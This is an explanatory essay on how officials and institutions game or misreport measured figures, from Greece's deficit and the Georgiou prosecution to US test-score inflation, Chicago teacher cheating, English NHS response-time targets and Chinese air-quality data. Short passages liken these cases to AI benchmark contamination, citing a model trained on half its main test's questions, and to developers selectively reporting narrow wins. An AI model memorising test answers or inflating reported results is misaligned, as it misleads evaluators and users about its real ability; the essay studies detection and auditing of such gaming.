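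Greece had misreported before. It joined the euro in 2001 on the basis of a 1999 deficit reported as 1.8% of GDP. In 2004, after a change of government and an investigation by Eurostat, the figure was revised to 3.4%, above the limit for joining.

The larger scandal concerned 2009. Successive reports of that year's deficit were as follows:

| Date of report | Who was responsible | 2009 deficit (% of GDP) |
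|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | New Democracy government | 3.7 (planned) |
| October 2009 | New Pasok government | 12.5 (planned) |
| April 2010 | Greek statistics office, with Eurostat's reservations | 13.6 |
| November 2010 | New statistics authority, accepted by Eurostat | 15.4 |

Only part of the increase in Greece's deficit figure was misreporting. The first figure was a forecast, and in January 2010 the European Commission attributed the October jump to the economic crisis and election-year overspending as well as accounting decisions. The 2008 figure is a clearer test because that year was already over. Eurostat accepted Greece's reported figure of 5.0% in April 2009, but six months later Greece raised it to 7.7%. Eurostat had approved a wrong figure because it had seen only the material the Greek authorities supplied.

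The Commission's report found that Greek officials had deliberately misreported data and that the statistics were open to political pressure and the electoral cycle. Officials could lower the reported deficit without inventing figures, by leaving unpaid hospital bills off the books or counting a loss-making state company as a business outside the government. In 2001 Greece had also arranged currency deals with Goldman Sachs that worked like a loan but did not appear in its public debt. Eurostat did not learn of them until 2010.

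Ministers gained from the low deficit figures because they could spend before an election without an open dispute with the EU. Greece could also borrow almost as cheaply as Germany until the true figures came out. An incoming government has the opposite incentive, since a bad figure for its predecessor's last year makes its own record look better. New Democracy had this incentive after replacing Pasok in 2004, and Pasok had it in 2009. A new government is therefore well placed to expose a false figure, but its replacement could be too high, which is why Eurostat's acceptance of the 15.4% figure matters.

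### Eurostat's new powers

The European Commission asked for stronger powers to inspect national accounts in 2005, after the first Greek revision. Member governments, which would themselves be inspected, approved only a limited version. They gave way after the second Greek revision, and a regulation of July 2010 let Eurostat's inspectors see the accounts of government bodies at every level, including the detailed records behind the totals, when they found significant problems with a country's data.

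A second regulation, passed in 2011, lets the EU fine a euro country up to 0.2% of its GDP for misrepresenting its deficit or debt, whether on purpose or through serious negligence. The first fine, in 2015, went to Spain because the region of Valencia had left health spending out of its reports for years. It was about €19 million, roughly a hundredth of the maximum. That is small for a national government, though the public finding also embarrassed Spain.

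Eurostat can now inspect government records itself, which it could not do when it accepted Greece's deficit figure of 5.0%. It still visits a limited number of offices, and in 2009 and 2010 the Greek authorities, under new leadership, opened their records themselves.

### The prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

Greece created a new statistics authority, ELSTAT, in 2010 and appointed Andreas Georgiou as its president. Bankingnews' *Δικαιώθηκε μετά από 15 χρόνια ο άνθρωπος που «έσπασε» το απόστημα* (2026) describes him as an economist who had made his career at the IMF and owed the appointment to international pressure. In November 2010 he published the 15.4% deficit figure. The Economist's *The hounding of Greece’s former statistics chief is disturbing* (2018) reported that Eurostat had verified his numbers and his method.

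Employees of ELSTAT, the Greek statistics agency, accused its president, Andreas Georgiou, of inflating the deficit. The accusation first appeared in September 2011, and prosecutors brought charges in 2013, according to *A Statistician's View* (2023) in *Amstat News*, the American Statistical Association's magazine. Miranda Xafa, an economist who supports Georgiou, wrote in *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (2025) that some in the New Democracy party believed the figure had pushed Greece deeper into austerity.

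Georgiou's revision of the 2009 deficit may have made later targets stricter, but it cannot have caused the rescue. The IMF and the euro countries agreed the first rescue loan, with its spending cuts, in May 2010, and he took office that August. Of the 11.7 points added to the deficit, 9.9 came before he arrived and 1.8 came from his revision. In 2019 an appeals council acquitted him for the third time of inflating the figure, after prosecutors had twice reopened the case. The American Statistical Association's *Tentative Justice Won for Greece’s Georgiou* (2021) mentions a further investigation into the same complaint, begun in September 2016, that also named officials of Eurostat and the IMF who had checked the figure.

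A second charge, breach of duty, was procedural. The prosecutor argued that Georgiou had not consulted his fellow board members about the revised deficit and had still been an IMF employee while running ELSTAT, according to Proto Thema's *Prosecutor says Greece’s former statistics boss is guilty* (2017). Working for an international lender while measuring the debtor's finances is a conflict of interest, and the complaint deserved an answer. But the court convicted him in August 2017 for failing to put the figures to a vote and gave him a two-year suspended sentence. The Supreme Court rejected his appeal in 2018.

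The dispute was over who decides a statistic. Georgiou relied on the European Statistics Code of Practice, which gives the head of a statistics office sole responsibility for methods and releases. His opponents held that Greek law gave the board a say. A board can usefully question a chief statistician's method, and one person with sole control can make mistakes. But if the board votes on the number itself, a majority could block publication of a figure it dislikes, however good the evidence for it.

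In March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Greece had violated Georgiou's right to a fair trial on this charge. The government challenged the ruling in June and withdrew its challenge in July (Amstat News, 2023). The ruling did not settle who should have approved the figures. Greece's Supreme Court reopened the case in 2025, a decision the International Statistical Institute welcomed (ISI, 2025). Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026) reported on 14 September 2026 that the court had annulled the conviction, almost sixteen years after Georgiou published the corrected deficit.

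Georgiou had also been sued for defending himself. In 2014 he asked in a press release why he was being prosecuted for data that Eurostat fully accepted, while Greek courts had never investigated the faulty figures sent before his time. Nikolaos Stromblos, a former ELSTAT executive and a key prosecution witness, sued him over it. In 2017 a court found Georgiou liable for simple slander, which in Greek law can include true statements that damage someone's reputation. In 2023 the Supreme Court annulled the decision that had upheld this judgment. Xafa's account of the lawsuit, *The judicial ordeal of ELSTAT’s Andreas Georgiou continues*, mentions no investigation of the earlier figures even by 2024. If there was none, a Greek official who left a false deficit figure alone ran less legal risk than the one who corrected it.

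## State school tests and the national test that schools could not coach for

American states test pupils in reading and mathematics every year, and these tests resemble AI benchmarks more closely than growth or deficit figures do. A state's education department sets the questions and the pass mark, then publishes scores that reflect on the government running the schools. In Texas in the 1990s, pupils had to pass the state test to graduate from high school, and scores affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Schools could also coach pupils for the test, because Texas released the questions each year and wrote very similar ones for the next.

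Researchers can check state scores against the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that dates from the 1960s. It has covered individual states since 1990, testing samples of pupils in a few grades and subjects. If Texas children have become better readers, their scores should rise on both the state test and NAEP.

### Texas

Scores on the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) rose so fast in the 1990s that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000), a study for the research organisation RAND, compared the gains with those on NAEP. It used effect sizes rather than pass rates, which depend on where officials set the pass mark. An effect size is the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. Teaching Tennessee pupils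 in small classes, for example, raised their third-grade reading scores by about 0.25 standard deviations.

Fourth-grade reading allows the fairest comparison because both tests covered 1994 to 1998. On NAEP, white pupils in Texas gained 0.13 and black and Hispanic pupils gained 0.15, much like pupils in the rest of the country. On TAAS, white pupils gained 0.31 and the other groups gained up to 0.49, so gains on the state test were two to three times as large.

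The two tests also showed different gaps between white and black pupils. On NAEP, the average white fourth-grader was one standard deviation ahead of the average black fourth-grader in reading in 1998, a slightly larger gap than in 1994. On TAAS, the gap was about half as large and had narrowed substantially. TAAS may have been too easy for the strongest pupils, who could not show further progress once they were answering nearly everything correctly. That would explain some of the narrowing, but it would also have held down the overall TAAS gains, which makes their size harder to explain.

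Klein and colleagues then gave three other tests in mathematics and science to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the pupils had taken TAAS. Schools with high averages on one test usually have high averages on others, and school averages on the three other tests had correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 with one another (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). Their correlations with the TAAS averages were only −0.07 to 0.21, so a school's TAAS result gave almost no indication of how its pupils would do on the other three tests.

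Individual pupils' TAAS scores did agree moderately with their scores on the other tests. This suggests that the distortion mainly affected comparisons between schools, as would happen if some schools prepared for TAAS much more intensively than others. The researchers considered narrow test preparation a plausible cause, since teachers reported using a lot of class time for it and some schools hired outside contractors. But they had not observed teaching in the schools, and they warned that the 20 schools were not representative of the state.

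Texas could reply that its test followed its own curriculum, so schools that taught the curriculum well should gain more on TAAS than on a national test. The measurement specialist Robert Linn, quoted in the study, made the similar point that a difference in trends "does not prove that NAEP is right". Klein and colleagues answered by asking how different reading and mathematics in Texas could be from the same subjects in the rest of the country. Their answer is persuasive for fourth-grade reading, but it does not show how much of the extra gain on TAAS was real learning of material that NAEP left out.

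### Kentucky and score inflation

Kentucky could not easily use the curriculum argument, because it had designed its test, KIRIS, to measure skills similar to those on NAEP. The testing researcher Daniel Koretz told Education Week (2008) that fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test between 1992 and 1994 but fell slightly on NAEP. He called the state gains "bogus".

Kentucky used the scores to decide which schools received cash rewards and which came under state supervision. In 1995 a five-member panel commissioned by the legislature concluded that the tests were not reliable enough for this (Harp 1995, Education Week). Teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues 1996) credited the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills. The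 education department's spokeswoman still said in December 1997 that officials were "real happy with the gains over the last five years" (White 1997, *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers*).

Score inflation is a rise in test scores that exceeds the rise in what pupils have learned. Koretz explained in Education Week that a test, like an opinion poll, uses a small sample of a subject to estimate the whole. The estimate is good until teachers have a strong reason to concentrate on the sampled part. Suppose a pupil has mastered 50 of the 100 topics in a course, including 10 of the 20 that the test always covers, and so scores 50%. If the teacher spends more time on the tested topics, the pupil might master eight more of those and eight fewer of the others. The score rises to 90%, but the pupil still knows 50 topics. A test that drew its 20 topics at random from all 100 would still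 give an average score of 50%.

Nobody in this example cheated, and every tested topic belongs in the course. This is why Koretz argued that matching a test to the curriculum does not prevent score inflation. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook for testing specialists, supports his view that evidence gathered when little depends on a test is not enough to justify using the test for accountability.

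### Why NAEP was harder to coach for

NAEP's questions come from frameworks that a separate governing board sets by national consensus, so a state cannot make the test easier. The organisers choose the schools, and trained staff give the test instead of the pupils' own teachers, though in some states these staff may work for the local school district. Each pupil answers only a sample of the questions, so the test can cover far more of the subject than one child could in a single sitting. Because the test is secure and broad, a teacher would have little idea what to coach a class on.

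A teacher would also gain little from coaching pupils for NAEP. NAEP typically tests about 1,750 pupils in 100 schools for each state, grade and subject (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026, *Two Watches*). It gives no results for individual pupils or schools, so a principal cannot win a bonus or lose a job over the test. The results still matter to governors, who have to explain a poor state ranking but do not teach the pupils who take the test.

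Schools could still affect NAEP results by choosing which pupils took the test. Klein and colleagues cite evidence that Texas excluded a growing share of disabled pupils from NAEP while the national share fell, which would have inflated even the state's modest gains. Kentucky's NAEP reading gains between 1994 and 1998 raised the same question. *Impact of Exclusion Rates on NAEP 1994 to 1998 Grade 4 Reading* (Wise, 1999), an official study, estimated how the excluded pupils would have scored. Richard Innes, an airline pilot who had first questioned the gains, told Education Week (1999) that the estimates were too generous.

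A small sample also makes NAEP imprecise. *Two Watches*, by reardon and colleagues, compared 628 pairs of two-year changes on state tests and NAEP between 2009 and 2024, leaving out the pandemic years. Gains on state tests were larger by an average of 0.045 standard deviations every two years. NAEP's typical error in measuring one state's two-year change was about the same size, at 0.044. NAEP can therefore show that state tests as a group run high, but it usually cannot show that a particular state inflated its scores over two years. The Texas discrepancy in reading was several times larger and covered four years, so chance is a much less likely explanation.

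The three researchers don't attribute the whole excess to inflation, since state tests may also measure real progress in material that NAEP does not cover. They found that the biased state scores are still useful, because state tests include nearly every pupil and so have little sampling noise. When the researchers combined both sources, adjusting for the usual excess and for how loosely the two trends agree, the typical error in estimating a state's NAEP trend fell from 0.046 to 0.022 in data from 2015 onwards. An auditor with a small secure test could use a sponsor's larger test in the same way, provided that the sponsor's usual excess stays roughly constant.

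### Cheating in Chicago classrooms

Some teachers changed their pupils' answers. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Jacob and Levitt looked for this in Chicago, where the school district gave them every answer that pupils in grades three to eight had marked on a multiple-choice test between 1993 and 2000. They had no access to the answer sheets, so they could not look for erasures.

Their first signal was a jump in scores that vanished the next year. A good teacher's pupils keep much of what they have learned, but pupils whose teacher corrected their answers have nothing to keep. For each class, the economists calculated

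signal = g² + (1 − h)²,

where g is the class's rank among all classes for its gain this year, from 0 to 1, and h is the same pupils' rank for their gain the following year. An average class, with 0.5 in both years, gets 0.5. A class that ranks 0.95 this year and 0.5 the next, as an excellent teacher's might, gets about 1.15. One that ranks 0.95 and then 0.05 gets about 1.8.

The second signal was an odd pattern of answers. Jacob and Levitt searched for identical runs of answers that were unlikely for the pupils who gave them, and for answers that were too similar across the class, especially if the similarity was limited to some of the questions. They also looked for classes that missed easy questions and got hard ones right. If fifteen weak pupils all answer the last five questions correctly, someone else most likely filled them in.

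Suspicious answers and vanishing gains can each occur by chance. In most classes the two were only weakly related, but the share of classes with vanishing gains rose steeply among those with the most suspicious answers. The economists calculated how many classes would have shown both signals if the weak relationship had held throughout, and counted the excess as cheating. They estimated that between 3.4% and 5.6% of classrooms cheated on at least one of four tests in a given year, depending on how strictly a suspicious class was defined.

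The true share was probably higher, because Jacob and Levitt's method missed much of the cheating they simulated by altering real answer sheets. It caught a teacher who changed six answers for half the class less than 60% of the time, and one who changed three answers for a quarter of the class 4% of the time. It wrongly flagged about 2% of simulated good teachers with gains as large as those from the six changed answers.

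The strongest evidence came from a retest in spring 2002. The district let the researchers choose more than 100 classrooms to take another test a few weeks after the official one, under conditions that prevented cheating. The table shows the average gain since spring 2001, in points on the test's scale.

| Classrooms | Reading, official test | Reading, retest | Mathematics, official test | Mathematics, retest |
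|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Ordinary gains and suspicious answers | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains and normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

The district's average gain on the official test was 14.3 points in reading and 16.9 in mathematics. The classes in the first row lost more than half their reading gain and ended slightly below that average. Those in the second row seem to have had weak teachers who cheated to look average. A check limited to very high results would have missed them. The classes in the third row kept nearly all their gains, so the method could also be used to clear honest teachers. The district then used the results to discipline staff.

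Cheating increased when more depended on the scores. From 1996, Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached national norms in reading, and it began holding back pupils who failed in certain grades. Cheating then rose sharply in low-achieving classes but not in average or strong ones, which had little to fear. This happened even though the district had not yet closed and restaffed any elementary school on probation. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils, and so had more opportunity to cheat, were 0.67 percentage points more likely to do so, compared with a rate of 1.1% per test on the strictest definition. Many sponsors of state-backed models also test their own models.

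### Gains that were real

Texas did make progress in one subject, mathematics. Its fourth-graders' NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations from 1992 to 1996, well above the national increase. Their TAAS gains were larger, but even a gain of 0.25 matches the effect of small classes in Tennessee. The state's testing programme may explain only part of the NAEP gain, because the period measured began two years before Texas introduced the programme in full.

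Another RAND team, led by David Grissmer, had praised Texas's NAEP gains earlier in 2000. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* notes that the critical study by Klein and colleagues appeared two weeks before that year's presidential election, in which the state's governor, George W. Bush, was a candidate. The two studies conflict less than the headlines suggested. Grissmer's team compared Texas with other states after allowing for pupils' backgrounds, and found that Texas scored well. Klein's team asked whether the gains on the state's own test were believable, and those gains could be inflated even if the state's schools were good.

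Jacob and Levitt also cite six earlier studies suggesting that rewards and penalties tied to test scores can raise achievement, and the honest classes in their retest had made large gains that lasted. This evidence supports discounting a score that carries rewards, but not ignoring it.

Richard Phelps, a testing researcher who disagrees with Koretz, argues in *Source of Lake Wobegon* that scholars have relied on weak evidence to blame high stakes for score inflation and should look at lax security. The Chicago results support both explanations. Cheating was more common where teachers handled their own pupils' tests, which is a security failure, but it also rose when the penalties increased. Better security would have stopped teachers from altering answer sheets, but not from narrowing lessons to tested topics.

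### Where the comparison with AI models fails

A held-out test of the same skills measures the overstatement in a contaminated AI benchmark score, as it does for a school's inflated score. But contamination is usually cruder than what happened in Texas. Pupils there practised types of question, whereas K2 Think's training data included half the questions in its main mathematics test, which is closer to a Chicago teacher keeping a copy of the exam. Drilled pupils also learn some reading or arithmetic, but a model that memorises answers may learn nothing else.

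Some of NAEP's protections do not transfer to AI models. The organisers can give 1,750 pupils different parts of the test so that no school sees all of it. But a single model usually has to answer every question, and if it runs on the developer's computers, the developer receives the whole test. An evaluator can safely reuse a question only if it runs the model on its own machines or can trust the developer not to keep a copy.

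### Lowering the pass mark

States usually report the share of pupils who are "proficient", meaning those who score above a mark the state chooses. If scores follow a bell curve and 41% of pupils are proficient, lowering the mark by a quarter of a standard deviation raises the share to 51%, even if pupils' scores don't change. After Wisconsin lowered its marks in 2024, more than 50% of its elementary pupils were proficient in mathematics and reading, up from 41% the year before, according to The Free Press.

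Oklahoma released improved test results in 2024 without telling the public that it had lowered its standards, according to FutureEd, an education research centre. State records obtained by a local news organisation showed that scores under the old standards would have been the same as the year before or slightly lower. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of Oklahoma pupils who were proficient on NAEP fell in reading and rose slightly in mathematics. Palmer of the news site Oklahoma Watch reported that the state has since raised its standards again.

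A state that lowers its proficiency mark is not always overstating its results, because the old mark may have been too high. In August 2025 Illinois lowered its marks in mathematics and English and raised its mark in science, according to Chalkbeat's *Illinois lowers state test proficiency cut scores in math, English language arts* (2025). The Illinois State Board of Education argued from NAEP comparisons that its previous marks in mathematics and English had been harder to reach than almost any other state's. McGrath's *Comparing States’ Standards for Proficiency in Math and Reading* (2026) placed the states' 2024 marks on the NAEP scale. These rough estimates show a very high mark in Illinois for mathematics but not for reading, so the state's argument is stronger for mathematics. They also put Kansas's old marks above NAEP's own proficient level in three of four cases, which supports the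 state's 2025 description of its new marks as correcting a misalignment.

The larger problem in Illinois was that nobody could compare the new results with the old. The state expected the lower pass marks to add 12 percentage points to its proficiency rate in reading and 10 in mathematics, according to Illinois Policy, a campaign group that opposed the change. Chalkbeat's *Illinois proposes lowering scores students need to be deemed proficient* (2025) reported that the state superintendent said Illinois would not publish results under the old marks. Chicago's school district showed that a fair comparison would have been easy by applying the new marks to its own results from earlier years, which let parents see three years of results on one standard, Chalkbeat reported.

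Outsiders can use NAEP to see how far a state's definition of proficient falls short of the national one. McGrath found that Iowa and Virginia had the lowest cutoffs for proficiency in 2024, on average about 40 points, or one standard deviation, below NAEP's proficient level. He also found that many states' cutoffs had fallen on the NAEP scale since 2022. He attributes this mainly to state scores rising faster than NAEP scores, which would lower the effective standard even if officials never changed the cutoff.

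In November 2026 Pennsylvania's education department proposed new cut scores, the marks that separate performance levels, for tests that pupils had taken in the spring. Officials said the change would make scoring more accurate and classify more pupils as "advanced". The State Board of Education rejected the plan by nine votes to five, with one abstention. According to *Pennsylvania board rejected changes to state cut scores* (Redelmeier, 2026), several members objected that the department had rushed the plan and left the public too little time to comment. Others questioned using 2026 as the new baseline, because all districts had to test online for the first time that spring and many had technical problems. The department now has to score the tests under the old cut scores, so districts will wait longer for the official results of about 900,000 pupils.

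## Ambulance and emergency department targets in England

Jacob and Levitt found cheating in Chicago by examining pupils' individual answers. Inspectors of England's National Health Service (NHS) found altered ambulance records just by counting how many calls staff had logged at each response time.

The NHS is tax-funded and free to patients, and local public bodies called trusts run its hospitals and ambulances. From 2001 until 2005 the government published a yearly rating of zero to three stars for each hospital trust, and it extended the system to ambulance trusts in 2002. The ratings depended mostly on a few key targets, most of them for waiting times. Trusts with three stars gained more freedom from central control, while the chief executives of trusts with none could lose their jobs. In the first year the health secretary called the 12 hospitals without a star the "dirty dozen". *Hitting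 and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that six of these hospitals' chief executives lost their jobs.

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls this regime "targets and terror" and compares it with Soviet production planning. In the payoff rule, star ratings greatly raised b, the gain from each extra point, but did little to raise p, the chance of exposure, because trusts supplied much of the data themselves and nobody audited it systematically.

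### The eight-minute target

Category A emergency calls may be immediately life-threatening, and the government wanted ambulance crews to reach 75% of them within eight minutes. In 2000–01, before star ratings, three of England's 32 ambulance trusts met the target, and the slowest reached 42% of these calls in time. In 2004–05, 26 of 31 trusts met it, and the slowest reached 68%.

Wales set the same target for 2001 but did not rank its services or threaten managers. The Welsh service missed it, and also missed the lower targets of 65% in 2004 and 60% in 2005. English trusts earned no stars for reaching less urgent calls within eight minutes, and they made almost no progress on those calls. The pressure changed the reported figures, but these comparisons can't show how much of the change came from faster ambulances and how much from better-looking records.

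Bevan and Hood describe how, in unaltered records, the number of calls declines a little unevenly as response times get longer, while in altered records it jumps just before eight minutes and drops sharply just after. A crew already driving at full speed can do little to arrive a few seconds sooner, so staff most likely rewrote times of between eight and nine minutes. The Commission for Health Improvement, then the NHS inspectorate, found evidence of such "corrections" in about a third of ambulance trusts.

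The inspectorate tested suspicious trusts by fitting a trend line to the calls logged with response times between 7:01 and 8:00. It then extended the line over the next minute and checked whether the number of calls logged there fell outside a 95% prediction range. For example, a service with 3,000 calls a year might actually respond to 520 of them between 7:01 and 8:00 and 480 in the following minute. If staff move 180 calls across the eight-minute limit, the logged counts become 700 and 300, and the service's score rises by six percentage points.

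The test would easily detect this, but it would exaggerate the scale. The trend line is based on the minute that now includes the moved calls, so it predicts at least 660 calls for the next minute. The shortfall then looks like 360 calls, twice the true number.

Innocent rounding can also produce spikes. One trust had a spike at every whole minute because staff entered many of the times by hand and rounded them. Comparing the spike at the limit with those at other round numbers helps to rule this out.

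The inspectorate estimated that corrections to recorded times raised a trust's performance by at most 6%, while some trusts had improved by up to 20% since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin, one of whom did the analysis, conclude that the ratings produced substantial real gains. Some trusts had made changes that could explain these gains, such as Essex, which improved its staffing and bought new vehicles. But the 6% estimate covers only rewritten times, and trusts had other ways to raise their scores.

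### Reclassified calls and late clocks

A trust that reaches 700 of 1,000 category A calls in time scores 70%. If it later downgrades 67 of the 300 late calls to a less urgent category, its score rises to 75% (700 of 933). The rules left the definition of category A to local discretion, and the share of emergency calls that trusts put in it ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Staff at many trusts alleged that colleagues exploited this discretion, though the inspectorate found hard evidence only once.

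A trust could also shorten its recorded response times by starting the clock late. If crews reach 4% of patients between 8 minutes and 8 minutes 30 seconds, starting the clock 30 seconds late raises the trust's score against the eight-minute target by four percentage points. In 2006, after whistle-blowers contacted the NHS counter-fraud service, an audit found that six of the 31 trusts had recorded response times inaccurately. Some had started the clock late, some had not synchronised the switchboard's clocks with the paramedics', and some had changed a call's recorded urgency afterwards to fit the response time.

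Trusts could meet the target with accurate records and still harm some patients. Critics alleged that several trusts had moved ambulances from rural areas to towns, where crews could reach more people within eight minutes.

### The four-hour target

The government also wanted hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer emergency department patients within four hours. In 2002, 23% of patients stayed longer than that, but only 5.3% did in the spring of 2004.

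Bevan and Hood collected evidence that hospitals achieved some of this improvement by gaming the target. Doctors reported that hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations during the weeks when officials measured performance. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were sure the patients could be seen within four hours of entering. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96% of patients had left within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had. People may misremember how long they waited, so the 19-point gap is not an exact measure of overstatement. The survey figure had been 69% two years earlier, which suggests that waits did get shorter, but by less than the official figures implied.

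The strongest evidence of benefit comes from Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), who studied 24.7 million emergency visits between 2011 and 2013 in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*. They found a very large spike in departures just before the four-hour limit. To estimate the distribution of visit lengths without the target, they excluded visits of 180 to 400 minutes and fitted a smooth curve to the rest. Excluding visits on both sides of the limit avoids the flaw in the ambulance test. They estimated that the target shortened visits in the 180-to-400-minute range by 19 minutes on average.

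Patients leaving just before the limit were 4.6 percentage points more likely to enter a hospital ward than Gruber and colleagues' model predicted, yet they received no measurable extra treatment there. The economists think staff used many of the extra admissions as "placeholders" to stop the clock. But deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%, among the patients affected. The fall was largest for the most serious diagnoses, where waits had shortened most, so faster care is a more likely cause than the extra admissions.

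This estimate assumes that staff did not choose healthier patients to hurry through. The patients' ages and the share arriving by ambulance support that assumption, although staff hurried slightly more women than men. The economists also argue that hospitals did not simply falsify times, because many narrowly missed the target and paid fines that a few false entries would have avoided. This shows some hospitals were honest, but others may not have been. The extra admissions are better evidence that staff actually moved patients.

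Kelman and Friedman's *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, which covered all 155 hospital trusts, was similarly favourable. It found that emergency waits improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and it found no evidence of the harmful side effects critics had predicted.

### Waiting lists for planned operations

The government also set a maximum wait for planned hospital treatment, starting at 18 months in 2001 and falling in steps to six months by the end of 2005. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared changes in England with those in Scotland, which had shared England's health policy until 1999 and did not adopt the regime. The targets shortened the average English wait by 13 days and the wait at the 90th percentile by 55 days. Hospitals admitted 11% more patients for planned treatment, and death rates did not rise.

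Waiting times in England did not cluster just below the limit. A hospital that kept patients waiting until just before one year's limit would have exceeded the next year's shorter one, which gave managers a reason to reduce all long waits.

Hospitals still manipulated their lists to some extent. Propper and colleagues measured the share of each hospital's patients who would pass the waiting limit unless treated within three months. For each extra percentage point in that share, a hospital admitted about 40 more patients per quarter, but it also removed about 14 from the list and suspended about eight. Some removals may have been reasonable upkeep of the list. The researchers concede that their death rates cover only patients who received treatment, so the rates would miss any harm to people dropped from the list.

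Other research is less favourable. According to a summary by OHE, a British health economics research organisation, Graham Cookson found that the targets cut waits but worsened other measures such as readmission rates. *Space, place and (waiting) time*, a critical history, cites research that found hospitals treated people who had waited longest ahead of those in more urgent need. Propper and colleagues found that the share of urgent patients admitted within two weeks did fall in England relative to Scotland, but the two countries had started to diverge before the targets came in.

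### What the shape of a distribution can reveal

A spike at a time limit is good evidence that people responded to the limit, but not that they falsified anything. Ambulance staff produced such a spike mostly by changing records, while hospital staff produced a similar one largely by moving patients.

| What staff do | Trace in the recorded times | What would settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite times just over the limit | Spike before the limit, gap after it | Original call and vehicle logs |
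| Hurry real cases through before the limit | The same spike and gap | Treatment records and patients' outcomes |
| Remove late cases by downgrading or delisting them | Gap after the limit, no spike before it | Follow-up of the removed cases |
| Start the clock late | None, because every time shifts equally | Independent timing |
| Round times to the nearest minute | Spikes at every whole minute | Comparison with other round numbers |

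The method needs many results near a known limit, and staff must have recorded them precisely enough to show a jump. A single benchmark announcement provides no distribution, and a 30-question test has only 31 possible scores. Readers could collect many sponsors' claims and count how often a state-backed model narrowly beats or narrowly loses to the rival named in the press release. A large excess of narrow wins would suggest selective reporting, but a developer that honestly keeps improving its model until it passes the rival would produce the same excess.

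### What targets assume

Bevan and Hood argue that a government managing by targets relies on two assumptions, one of which is that the measured part of a service can stand for the whole. This assumption failed when an eye department at a major hospital met its waiting target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

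The other assumption is that few people will game the numbers, and that targets won't turn honest managers into gamers. Some managers report their own failures, and others do their best and hide nothing. A third group shares the government's aims but manipulates figures when it has a reason and an opportunity. A few people actively conceal what they are doing. Officials who see only that a trust has met its target cannot tell which kind of manager runs it. If managers earn stars by gaming and lose their jobs for being honest, more of them will learn to game. In the investigations that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had manipulated figures, though these investigations were scattered and not a representative survey.

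Bevan and Hood suspect that ministers had reasons not to look harder. They compare the ministers to Admiral Nelson, who is said to have raised his telescope to his blind eye to avoid seeing a signal. Goodhart writes that authorities that set targets face the same temptation.

### Bevan and Hood's remedies

Bevan and Hood would keep targets but make them harder to game. Their first proposal is to leave some uncertainty about what inspectors will measure and when. Similarly, drivers who know where speed cameras are but not which are switched on have a reason to slow down at all of them. The government would explain the procedure in advance and publish the details afterwards.

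The drawback is that staff can't work towards a goal they don't know. Bevan and Hamblin argue that rankings change behaviour only if the public can easily understand them, and the vaguer Welsh and Scottish systems had little effect. A sensible compromise is to announce the aim and the scoring rule but keep the sample secret, as held-out tests do for AI models.

They also want an independent body to audit performance data, like the "Office of Performance Data" that the public management scholar Robert Behn has proposed. Existing checks were sporadic, but when auditors visited 41 hospital trusts in 2002, they found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

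Bevan and Hood's last proposal is more face-to-face scrutiny, including random visits. Inspectors first learned of the ambulance corrections while visiting trusts, and staff who would never write to a ministry may tell a visitor what is going on. Statistical monitoring alone is weaker against people who know about it. Harold Shipman, a family doctor, murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical check on deaths, applied to old records, would have flagged him in 1988, but Bevan and Hood think he would have kept his numbers below any threshold he knew about.

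The government did the opposite when it replaced star ratings. It relied more on trusts' self-assessments and on data it already held, and it made a commission with no staff based in the trusts responsible for auditing data quality. Between April 2005 and July 2006, control room staff at Wiltshire's ambulance service altered the response times of nearly 600 category A calls. The inspectorate had identified it as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier, and the service's leadership had changed at least twice since.

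## Pollution readings in China and India, before and after the measurer was changed

Ambulance services in England went on keeping their own records after inspectors caught them rewriting their response times. China's central government, by contrast, took away local officials' chance to edit air quality readings before passing them on. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the regulator ran a trial with economists that stopped some factories from choosing and paying the auditors who measured their emissions. Reported pollution rose in both places, though the air and water had not become dirtier.

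### How Chinese cities earned blue-sky days

From 2000, China's largest cities had to publish a daily air pollution index. Local staff measured sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide and PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres wide), converted each to a scale from 0 to 500, and published the highest of the three. A day that scored 100 or less counted as a "blue-sky day".

Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, explain how the central government graded 113 cities on these days. Air quality was worth 20 points in a yearly assessment. Between 2006 and 2010, a city where p per cent of days were blue-sky days earned

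points = 20 × (p − 30) / 55,

with full marks from 85% upwards. Each extra blue-sky day was therefore worth about a tenth of a point until the city had about 310 of them. City leaders' promotion depended partly on such results. A "model city" award also required 80% blue-sky days from 2003 and 85% from 2007, according to Chen, Jin and colleagues, in *Gaming in Air Pollution Data*. Across the 113 cities, the average share from 2001 to 2010 was 84.6%.

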